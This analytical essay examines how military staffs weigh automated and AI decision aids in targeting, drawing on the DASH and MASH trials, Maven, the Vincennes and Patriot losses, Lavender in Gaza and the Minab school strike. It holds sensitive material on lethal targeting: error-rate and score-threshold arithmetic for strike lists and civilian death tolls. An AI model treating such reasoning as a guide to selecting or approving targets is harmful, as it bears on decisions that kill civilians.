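DASH 3, held in September, required whole plans, such as for an airstrike or the protection of a drifting navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and the military team. In May 2026, a follow-up called MASH linked all three tasks, so that one tool's output became the next tool's input. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain on how much time this saved.

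| Trial | People without the tools | With the tools, or the tools alone |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers, errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, accuracy "on par" with people's |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% of the best tool's plans workable |
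| MASH | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time (one captain's account) |

Some of the gain in DASH 1 may have come from practice, because the battle managers always worked unaided first. Having half of them start with the tools would have controlled for this.

The official account of DASH 2 is more positive than Claude's. Claude said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he described a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Both accounts can be true if people's plans also failed quite often. The Department of War cites one case where 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per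 cent. The higher figure is a projection, not a result.

The speed figures mostly measure how fast the software writes plans. If a person needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the staff with the AI takes about ten minutes instead of eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for the unaided staff. If each check takes two minutes, the staff with the AI is slower, though it has more plans to choose from. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, about 90 of those 300 would be wrong, and no staff could read all 300 to find them.

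### What 97 per cent means

DASH 3 produced the most impressive figures. The Air Force counted a plan as good if it was "viable and tactically valid", but Henley doesn't give the criteria, the number of plans or the number of participants, or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. If they did know, or if the software's plans were neater, that may have affected the scores, just as longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers.

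The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. If seven tools each produced workable plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent through luck alone. Such luck can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but the winning tool would probably score somewhat lower in a second trial.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people often forgot or misremembered them. The company with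 the best tool had reworked the same documents into a form its software could read, and somebody would have to repeat that work in a war whenever the data changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing such plans was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could execute.

The trial was also a weak test of the fault Claude had described, because the DASH simulations didn't fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so a tool could score 97 per cent without accounting for which weapons fail in cloud.

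Error rates matter more when tools are linked. If a mistake at any step spoils the plan, three linked tools that are each right 97 per cent of the time will produce a sound plan about 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, that falls to about 34 per cent. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the MASH data were still being analysed and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no figure for how many plans were workable.

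MASH operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running behind it. This makes it easy for the Air Force to replace one tool with a better one. But unless the screen also identifies the tool, operators can't learn which tool to doubt, and they will trust a replacement based on how well the previous tool worked.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, has tested the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Maven gathers data from many sensors, uses image-recognition software to help soldiers find targets, and passes each strike request up the chain of command. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

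*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

The brief covers how the Army and its contractors built Maven but omits the details of how the system is used. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and attended one development exercise, in June 2023. This makes "matched" hard to interpret, because a cell that finds practice targets at the same rate as a wartime cell may not be as good at recognising a school or a decoy.

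Several sources give the 20-person figure, but they aren't independent. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Probasco for it, and Pfaff cites the same page. Neither would count as confirmation under NATO's grading rules.

Other reports concern speed. In the first Scarlet Dragon trial, in late 2020, soldiers found an inflatable tank in satellite images and passed its position to a Marine missile unit. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that this took more than 12 hours. By August 2024, it took less than a minute, according to a general quoted by C4ISRNET.

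Probasco also reports that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. A cell of 20 people would then have 72 seconds of one person's time per target, or 24 seconds each if three people had to review it.

One episode in the brief does concern how people weigh AI advice. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm had got worse when the weather changed, and the developers adjusted it. This is encouraging, since students in the ship experiments were often slow to notice such changes. But we can't tell from this episode how many other changes went unnoticed.

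### How accurate Maven is

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80 per cent of the time a week after combat trials began in late 2017. This is the earliest public figure for the software's performance.

Test results made public in early 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Maven had been trained mainly on desert scenes, and it did worse in other places. The 80 and 60 per cent figures for Maven come from different tests, and probably from different images and lists of objects, so the drop doesn't show that the software got worse.

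The Army still had reason to use software as well as analysts, because the analysts' 84 per cent applies only to images they look at. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate that one person would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from one company's satellites. If analysts have time for one image in ten and find 84 per cent of the targets in those, they find about 8 per cent of all targets. Software that scans every image and finds 60 per cent of the targets does far better, provided it doesn't produce too many false alarms. But once analysts look mainly at what the software has marked, the 40 per cent of targets it misses become errors of omission.

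Since then, Maven has spread through the US forces, which have used it in war against Iran. CSIS reports that its performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no accuracy figure. It does cite an anonymous official who says language models have made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The 60 per cent accuracy figure is now out of date, and no newer public measurement seems to have replaced it. There is also no public evidence of whether the software still does worse outside deserts.

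### Who does the judging

Pfaff, who watched the corps' experiments over four years, argues that the reduction in staff came both from faster software and from a change in the work staff do. In the older process, separate staff sections reviewed imagery, signals and reports by hand, then compared their findings in briefings. Software now does much of that, and the staff are supposed to spend the time they save on interpreting the result.

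He thinks the change is greatest at the second step of US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, where a staff works out what its observations mean. Software can connect a sighting to its context much faster than people can, but it can also mislead the staff if the data are biased or the staff treats a probability as a certainty.

A staff that uses AI software can be far more efficient and still spend less time on judgement and checking if it has far fewer people. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. His figure is rough, and he has a stake in the project. If it were true of a 2,000-person cell, that cell would have had the equivalent of 60 people analysing full time. A cell of 20 has at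 most 20, even if the software does all the gathering.

Pfaff divides the work between AI and people using a distinction by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may not become clearer with more data, so he leaves it to people. The division is sensible but hard to apply to a finished plan. A plan for an airstrike combines fuel calculations, which are a puzzle, with assumptions about how the enemy will react, which are a mystery. A staff that has rightly learned to trust the fuel calculations may give the assumptions about the enemy the same weight.

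He doesn't think a good track record is enough to justify trust in a plan. He is also wary of trusting output because it agrees with experience, since this can reinforce a commander's biases. He would instead judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its surroundings and helps a force adapt. He argues from doctrine and observation and has not tested this approach against the alternatives. He also admits that his account of the older process is a deliberate straw man. But if he is right that the judging is spread across people and software, a score for the software alone is a poor guide to how good the final decisions will be.

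### When to overrule the system

The published DASH and MASH results don't include how many recommendations the operators rejected, or how many they should have rejected. Henley quotes a lieutenant who was sceptical at the start of DASH 3 but came to trust the tools more because some outputs were "about 80% solutions", which gave her something to build on. To study how she weighed the advice, researchers would need to know whether she found the faulty 20 per cent.

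How often a staff should overrule an AI tool depends heavily on how reliable the tool is. Suppose a staff that rejects an AI plan has to write its own, and 48 per cent of its own plans work, as in DASH 3. Rejecting the AI's plan then makes sense only if that plan is less than 48 per cent likely to work. If 97 per cent of the tool's plans work, a warning sign would have to be about 35 times as common in bad plans as in good ones to justify rejection. If 70 per cent work, 2.5 times as common would be enough. If the staff can repair the plan, for instance by replacing the infrared weapon, much weaker evidence is enough to justify changing it.

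To measure whether a staff gets this right, an exercise would have to log at least the following for each decision:

- the staff's own judgement, with a probability, before the AI's output appears
- the AI's output, its stated confidence and the version of the software
- which other reports people opened, how old those were, and whether the AI had used them too
- the final decision, and whose approval each reviewer had already seen
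- whether the AI's recommendation was sound, including when the staff rejected it, as scored by judges who don't know its origin

Asking for a judgement first takes time and may make people think harder than usual, so the organisers could do it for only a random sample of decisions. They could withhold the AI's output in another random sample to see how well the staff decide without it.

Here too, good tools make so few errors that it is hard to measure how often staffs catch them. To estimate the share of bad plans a staff catches, accurate to within about ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 100 bad plans. A tool that is right 97 per cent of the time would have to produce more than 3,000 plans to yield that many. Researchers would need far fewer plans if they planted errors, including some that another source on the screen would expose and some that no other source would.

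The Air Force may already have part of this record, since the U.S. Department of War reports that researchers collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. The department has published only the general finding that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre. A log from MASH would be harder to interpret, because the organisers told operators to look for flaws in the software's reasoning. Operators told to do this probably catch more errors than a tired crew using the same tool on a routine shift.

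## Inquiries into air defence errors: the USS Vincennes and the Patriot

Air defence crews have misjudged how much weight to give information in combat, and official inquiries have reconstructed who had which information and when. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The ship and the batteries used automated software that followed rules engineers had written and did not learn from data, so it wasn't AI in today's sense. The crews still had to weigh its output against other people's reports, a flight schedule or an aircraft's failure to respond, with a few minutes at most to decide.

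### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes what followed, using crew testimony and data tapes from Aegis, the system that combined the ship's radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry.

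Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule. Flight 655 should have left 27 minutes earlier, and the next airliner wasn't due to leave for more than two hours.

About three minutes after detection, the supervisor reported a transponder code, Mode II 1100, that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Mode II is for military aircraft. Aegis recorded only one code from the airliner, 6760 in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. The supervisor had seen the Mode II code on a separate control unit, which picks up replies from a set distance and does not follow a moving aircraft. He had left it set to the area of the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

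Another operator then tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large screens. The captain's air warfare adviser told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but said to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link to check the identification. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

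The captain held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals consistent with a fighter. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later, according to the inquiry. All 290 people on the aircraft died.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew reports, at the time or soon after |
|---|---|---|
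| Transponder | Mode III 6760 throughout | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |
| Altitude in the last minute | Climbing from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed at firing | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The captain had known of a possible air threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and for most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

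### How a mistaken report outweighed correct data

The correct altitude was available on the crew's consoles but not on the large screens, which couldn't show it live. The captain did not usually read the figures on his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. His adviser had the same figures in front of him but passed on the petty officer's reports without checking them, and told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them." Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

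Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that it was not clear that they had reached this conclusion independently. The "F-14" tag had the same weakness, because it came from one man's reading of one control unit. A person who had heard his report and then saw the tag on the large screen could have taken it for confirmation.

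It is still unclear why the petty officer reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. The inquiry also offers two simpler explanations. He may have called out only the aircraft's falling range, which others mistook for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his display.

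The 445 knots that the crew reported might have been the speed of another aircraft. The Vincennes first shared the airliner's track under the number 4474, which later changed to 4131. About two minutes before the ship fired, an operator briefly selected 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The inquiry doesn't connect the two speeds, however, and it found that the data link had not mixed up the tracks.

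Much of the other evidence that the aircraft was hostile was weak, because an airliner would have looked much the same. The ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so an airliner bound for Dubai would head towards it. The aircraft was 3 to 4 miles off the centreline, but the airway was 20 miles wide and the ship's screen showed the airway only as a single line. The pilot did not answer the warnings, but he was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The lack of radar signals was consistent with an F-14 with its radar off, but none of the three US ships nearby detected the airliner's weather radar.

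Several weak signs can look like strong evidence when combined. Suppose each of these four facts is 1.2 times as likely to be seen with an attacker as with an airliner. If the facts are independent, together they raise a 20 per cent chance of attack to 34 per cent. A crew that took each fact to be twice as likely with an attacker would estimate the chance at 80 per cent.

The crew's starting estimate also depended on whether they thought of the aircraft that US ships usually challenged or of all the air traffic in the area. In the month before, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Seven went to F-14s, all after 17 June. A crew that relied on those challenges would expect a fighter. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf area each week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day.

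The crew of another American ship, the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, reached a different conclusion. Two of them judged the aircraft to be an airliner on the pilgrim route, and said they told the officer in charge, who did not remember being told. The ship's captain also decided the aircraft was no threat, partly because it wasn't heading close to his ship. The published timeline contains no message passing these judgements to the Vincennes.

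### What would have stopped the captain firing

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe also argued that even without the F-14 identification, the crew would have treated the aircraft as a possible attacker because it was approaching the ship and had not answered.

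This is partly a disagreement about how certain the captain needed to be. Suppose he put the chance of an attack at 80 per cent, and a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have lowered it to 57. That report would have saved the airliner if he required a 67 per cent chance before firing, but not if he required only 30 per cent. He had reasons to set a low threshold, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark by mistake the year before and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

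The inquiry doesn't support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Operators had entered the aircraft's identity, first as an assumed enemy and then as an F-14. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this. Its radar operators could not even tell how big a contact was.

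Aegis had the correct altitude, speed and transponder code. The code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along commercial routes. The case fits algorithm aversion poorly because Aegis gave no advice about the aircraft's identity for the crew to reject. The crew gave too little weight to correct measurements, and some may never have looked at them. Telling them to trust the screen more could have reinforced their mistake, because the large screen labelled the aircraft "F-14".

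The first public account also contained these mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first described the aircraft as diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The ship had reported 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one crew member's memory of that figure to a real reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

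### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the Patriot losses, the software itself misidentified the aircraft. On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, a Patriot battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

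Patriot classified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply from a friendly transponder. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, so it didn't reply when the Patriot system queried it. The cockpit may have shown no warning of the fault. The software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the aircraft, so if the Patriot crew also took it as confirmation, they would have counted the same evidence twice. It is unclear from the published summary whether they did.

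The battery lacked other sources of information that might have helped. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler transponder check that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but the Tornado might not have answered that check either if its transponder had lost power.

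Waiting would also have given the crew new evidence. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Against a real missile, the same delay could have killed the crew. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

Much less is public about the US Navy F/A-18, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 must therefore have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The published summary doesn't explain how the software made that mistake or what the crew checked before firing.

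The board found three general problems. The encrypted transponder system, Mode 4, performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had been taught to trust the software. That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

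With so many friendly aircraft, even very accurate software would have raised many false alarms. If it misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. At one in 1,000, there would have been 41 false missiles, and more than four-fifths of the missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew trained mainly to recognise missiles would have had little reason to expect so many false warnings.

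In another incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. The pilot may therefore have taken the tracking as evidence that the battery was hostile.

### What the two services asked of their crews

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the US Army managed Patriot with how the US Navy managed Aegis. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. They argue that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into how people use a system. They also argue that efforts to reduce the bias can work but will not prevent every accident, especially under stress.

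The British inquiry provides clear evidence of this for the Army. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the crews practised recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms. An operator who accepted the "missile" label was doing what the Army had taught, so it would be unfair to blame the error on a personal habit of relying too much on computers.

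The Navy left it to people to identify aircraft, but on the Vincennes they had become less able to check each other's work. For operations in the Gulf, the captain had moved his most trusted air warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in charge of the air warfare team. The officer beside the captain also had to handle radio reports about both the air and surface battles, so he had less time to examine the track. The petty officer thought the team's new leader was weak and took on a leading role himself, and by the end he was shouting his reports.

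The inquiries recommended changes that are compatible, though they seem to go in opposite directions. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control. Fogarty wanted designers to consider showing altitude on the Aegis large screens, and to find a way for the transponder control unit to follow the selected aircraft. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that officials also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators. These changes are compatible because a person can catch the software's errors only with a source of information that doesn't share them. More control would have done little for the Patriot crew if they could see only the software's classification and an unanswered query. The Vincennes crew had good data but needed a quicker way to see that it contradicted what their colleagues were saying.

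The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the services' policies. Aegis and Patriot had different tasks, the accidents were 15 years apart, and the Vincennes was in a gun battle at the time. A Navy crew running the Patriot battery in Kuwait might have fired too.

### What inquiries cannot show

Investigators already know the right answer, so the evidence for it stands out to them. Fogarty's team could compare the petty officer's reports with the aircraft's recorded altitude, second by second. The captain heard those reports over a crowded voice circuit during a gunfight, along with other reports that were correct.

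Investigators could not recover from the tapes what the captain and his adviser had selected on their consoles, so the account of what they looked at depends on testimony. Several crew members confidently remembered altitudes that the tapes contradict. Iran had not provided the flight recorder or any wreckage.

The inquiries also had limits. American officers investigated the Vincennes, and Crowe's review held Iran principally responsible for the deaths. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

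Inquiries start with failures, which is a more serious problem for judging how people weigh information. Eleven weeks before the Vincennes shot down an airliner and killed 290 people, another US ship, the Wainwright, fired at an Iranian aircraft that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. That aircraft was a military jet, so the same reasoning had identified a real threat. An inquiry into the airliner alone would make the reasoning look worse than its overall record.

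The nine ballistic missiles pose the same difficulty for Patriot. Crews who trusted the software against those missiles were right to do so, and the board judged at least eight of the nine interceptions successful. To tell whether crews trusted the software too much, researchers would also need to know how many friendly aircraft it misclassified without anyone firing, which neither the British nor the American summary gives. If crews held fire on 200 such aircraft, two losses would mean that they caught 99 per cent of the software's errors, but if they held fire on none, they caught none of its errors.

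## Reports on AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

The investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot losses published enough for outsiders to check much of their reasoning. But most of the evidence on how staffs used AI to help choose targets in recent wars comes from journalists' interviews with anonymous sources. The Israeli military disputes the main account of how it used AI in Gaza, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation of the strike that destroyed a school in Iran.

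### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

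According to these officers, the army knew that about one in ten names on the list had been marked wrongly. Intelligence staff had found this error rate by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand, and then received permission to use the list widely.

Checking that the target is a man can catch a woman the software has marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. If 10 of every 100 people on the list are civilians and 2 of those 10 are women, the check removes the 2 women and leaves 8 errors among 98 people. The list's accuracy rises from 90 per cent to about 92 per cent.

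Accepting such a list isn't necessarily a weighting error, because an officer could know how reliable it is and approve the strikes anyway. By the threshold formula, someone who approves every name on a list that is 90 per cent accurate is treating the harm of a mistaken strike as at most nine times the harm of leaving a real fighter alive. Commanders made that judgement about harm before any officer began his 20-second review.

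Commanders also chose the minimum score that put a person on the list. Abraham's sources said the length of the list kept changing with the army's definition of a Hamas operative. In an invented example, the 10,000 people with the highest scores are fighters 95 per cent of the time and the next 10,000 are fighters 75 per cent of the time. Lowering the minimum score to include the second group doubles the list but raises the number of errors from 500 to 3,000. The average accuracy is still 85 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how weak the evidence is against the people near the bottom of the list.

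The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that Lavender existed but disagree about how much people relied on it. A database that ranks people can be an AI decision-support system if officers act on the ranking. Records of how long the reviews took and how many names the reviewers rejected would settle much of the disagreement, but the military has not published them.

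### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff had just started calling parents to collect their children. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite photographs showed that at least five buildings inside the compound were also damaged, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

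Anybody can check some of the evidence behind the story. Satellite images from 2013 show roads connecting the school building to the rest of the base. A New York Times analysis carried by TribLive found that a barrier separated the two by September 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, Reuters also identified at least one American Tomahawk missile among the weapons that hit the cluster of buildings.

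Within days of the strike, Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) raised the possibility that the target data were out of date. It was published on 4 March, after NPR had reviewed commercial images of the damage.

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the compound. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission's conclusions are not legally binding. President Trump has at times suggested that Iran was to blame, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

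Sources also disagree on the death toll. The most detailed count comes from Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths. Its researchers identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees. The Associated Press gives a figure of 168 from Iranian state media as the total number of dead. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the same figure as the number of children killed and adds 14 adults.

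| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157, all named | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, as quoted in Gulf News | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The prosecutor said his count of 156 deaths replaced an earlier total of 168. This suggests that 168 originally included all the dead, and that some later reports counted the adults twice. Amnesty International also gives 156 deaths. The UN mission apparently does too, since it counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, including 22 in the other strike. If both organisations took the number from the prosecutor, their agreement adds little evidence for it. Airwars's count is better support because Airwars tried to match the prosecutor's names to other sources.

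### A correct observation in the wrong system

The only accounts of how the building became a target come from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's reporters give the fullest version in two articles, the first of which the Los Angeles Times published in June as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). According to their sources, an intelligence analyst looking at possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

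The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the building looked like a school and told one other person. It also reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. If that is right, the imagery dated from about 2019, two or three years after the school had been separated from the base, and should have been recent enough to show the wall. Old imagery would then explain less of the mistake than the old label, which gave reviewers an identification of the building before they looked at the imagery.

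The database that kept the label, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people to type in changes. Its replacement, MARS, is meant to automate more of that work but is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, but under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, after the strike, it is still the authoritative source for both targets and sites that forces must not strike.

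The United States has also had outdated target data for countries other than Iran. In the mid-2010s, some of its data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update their records on several thousand targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. A force that chooses to start a war at short notice will therefore start it with many old records.

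### From the record to the strike

In September, Bloomberg reporters described the Pentagon's investigation in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved told them that no single decision had caused the strike. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval arm was high on their list. The Minab site, which the database still classified as a Guard facility, went into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

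Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and sits between the original intelligence and later reviews by people such as lawyers and commanders. The officials said that much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, whereas it had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Everyone who later reviewed the target saw a record already in an organised list of recommendations. Unless they went back to the imagery, their approval added little evidence that the building was still military.

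Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm might have rechecked the target. Their checks include mapping a target's civilian surroundings, so they begin with a different question from the people who want to strike it. But the officials said that none of these staff reviewed the Minab site. The review was not compulsory, though it had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm teams across the Pentagon by about 90 per cent, and Central Command, which carried out the attack, had gone from ten such staff to one.

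Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, citing ProPublica, adds that Central Command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks. The painted playground and the website were the kind of evidence that such a team would look for, though the officials did not claim that a review would certainly have saved the school.

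Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reportedly did vet targets before the war, so either the vetting missed the school or the building was never vetted.

### What a missing warning is worth

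The officials said that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, and that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Anyone who expected such flags and saw none on the Minab record would have had a reason to think the record was current.

Whether they were right depends on whether Maven would have flagged an outdated record. Suppose an officer believes that the software flags 90 per cent of outdated records and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. A correct record is then nine times as likely to go unflagged as an outdated one. In the earlier ageing calculation, a ten-year-old record had a 57 per cent chance of still being correct. If the software didn't flag it, the officer would raise that to 92 per cent.

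If the software doesn't check for old data, a record will have no flag whether or not the site has changed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance should stay at 57 per cent. Even if the software caught half of the outdated records, with the same rate of false flags, a missing flag should raise the chance to only about 70 per cent.

This is an error of omission, but it differs from most of the laboratory cases, where the aid was supposed to raise alerts and sometimes failed. People who overestimate an aid's accuracy may correct the estimate after seeing a few mistakes, but they may not discover for years that they are wrong about what it checks, because most records are correct and a normal day looks the same whether or not the software is checking them.

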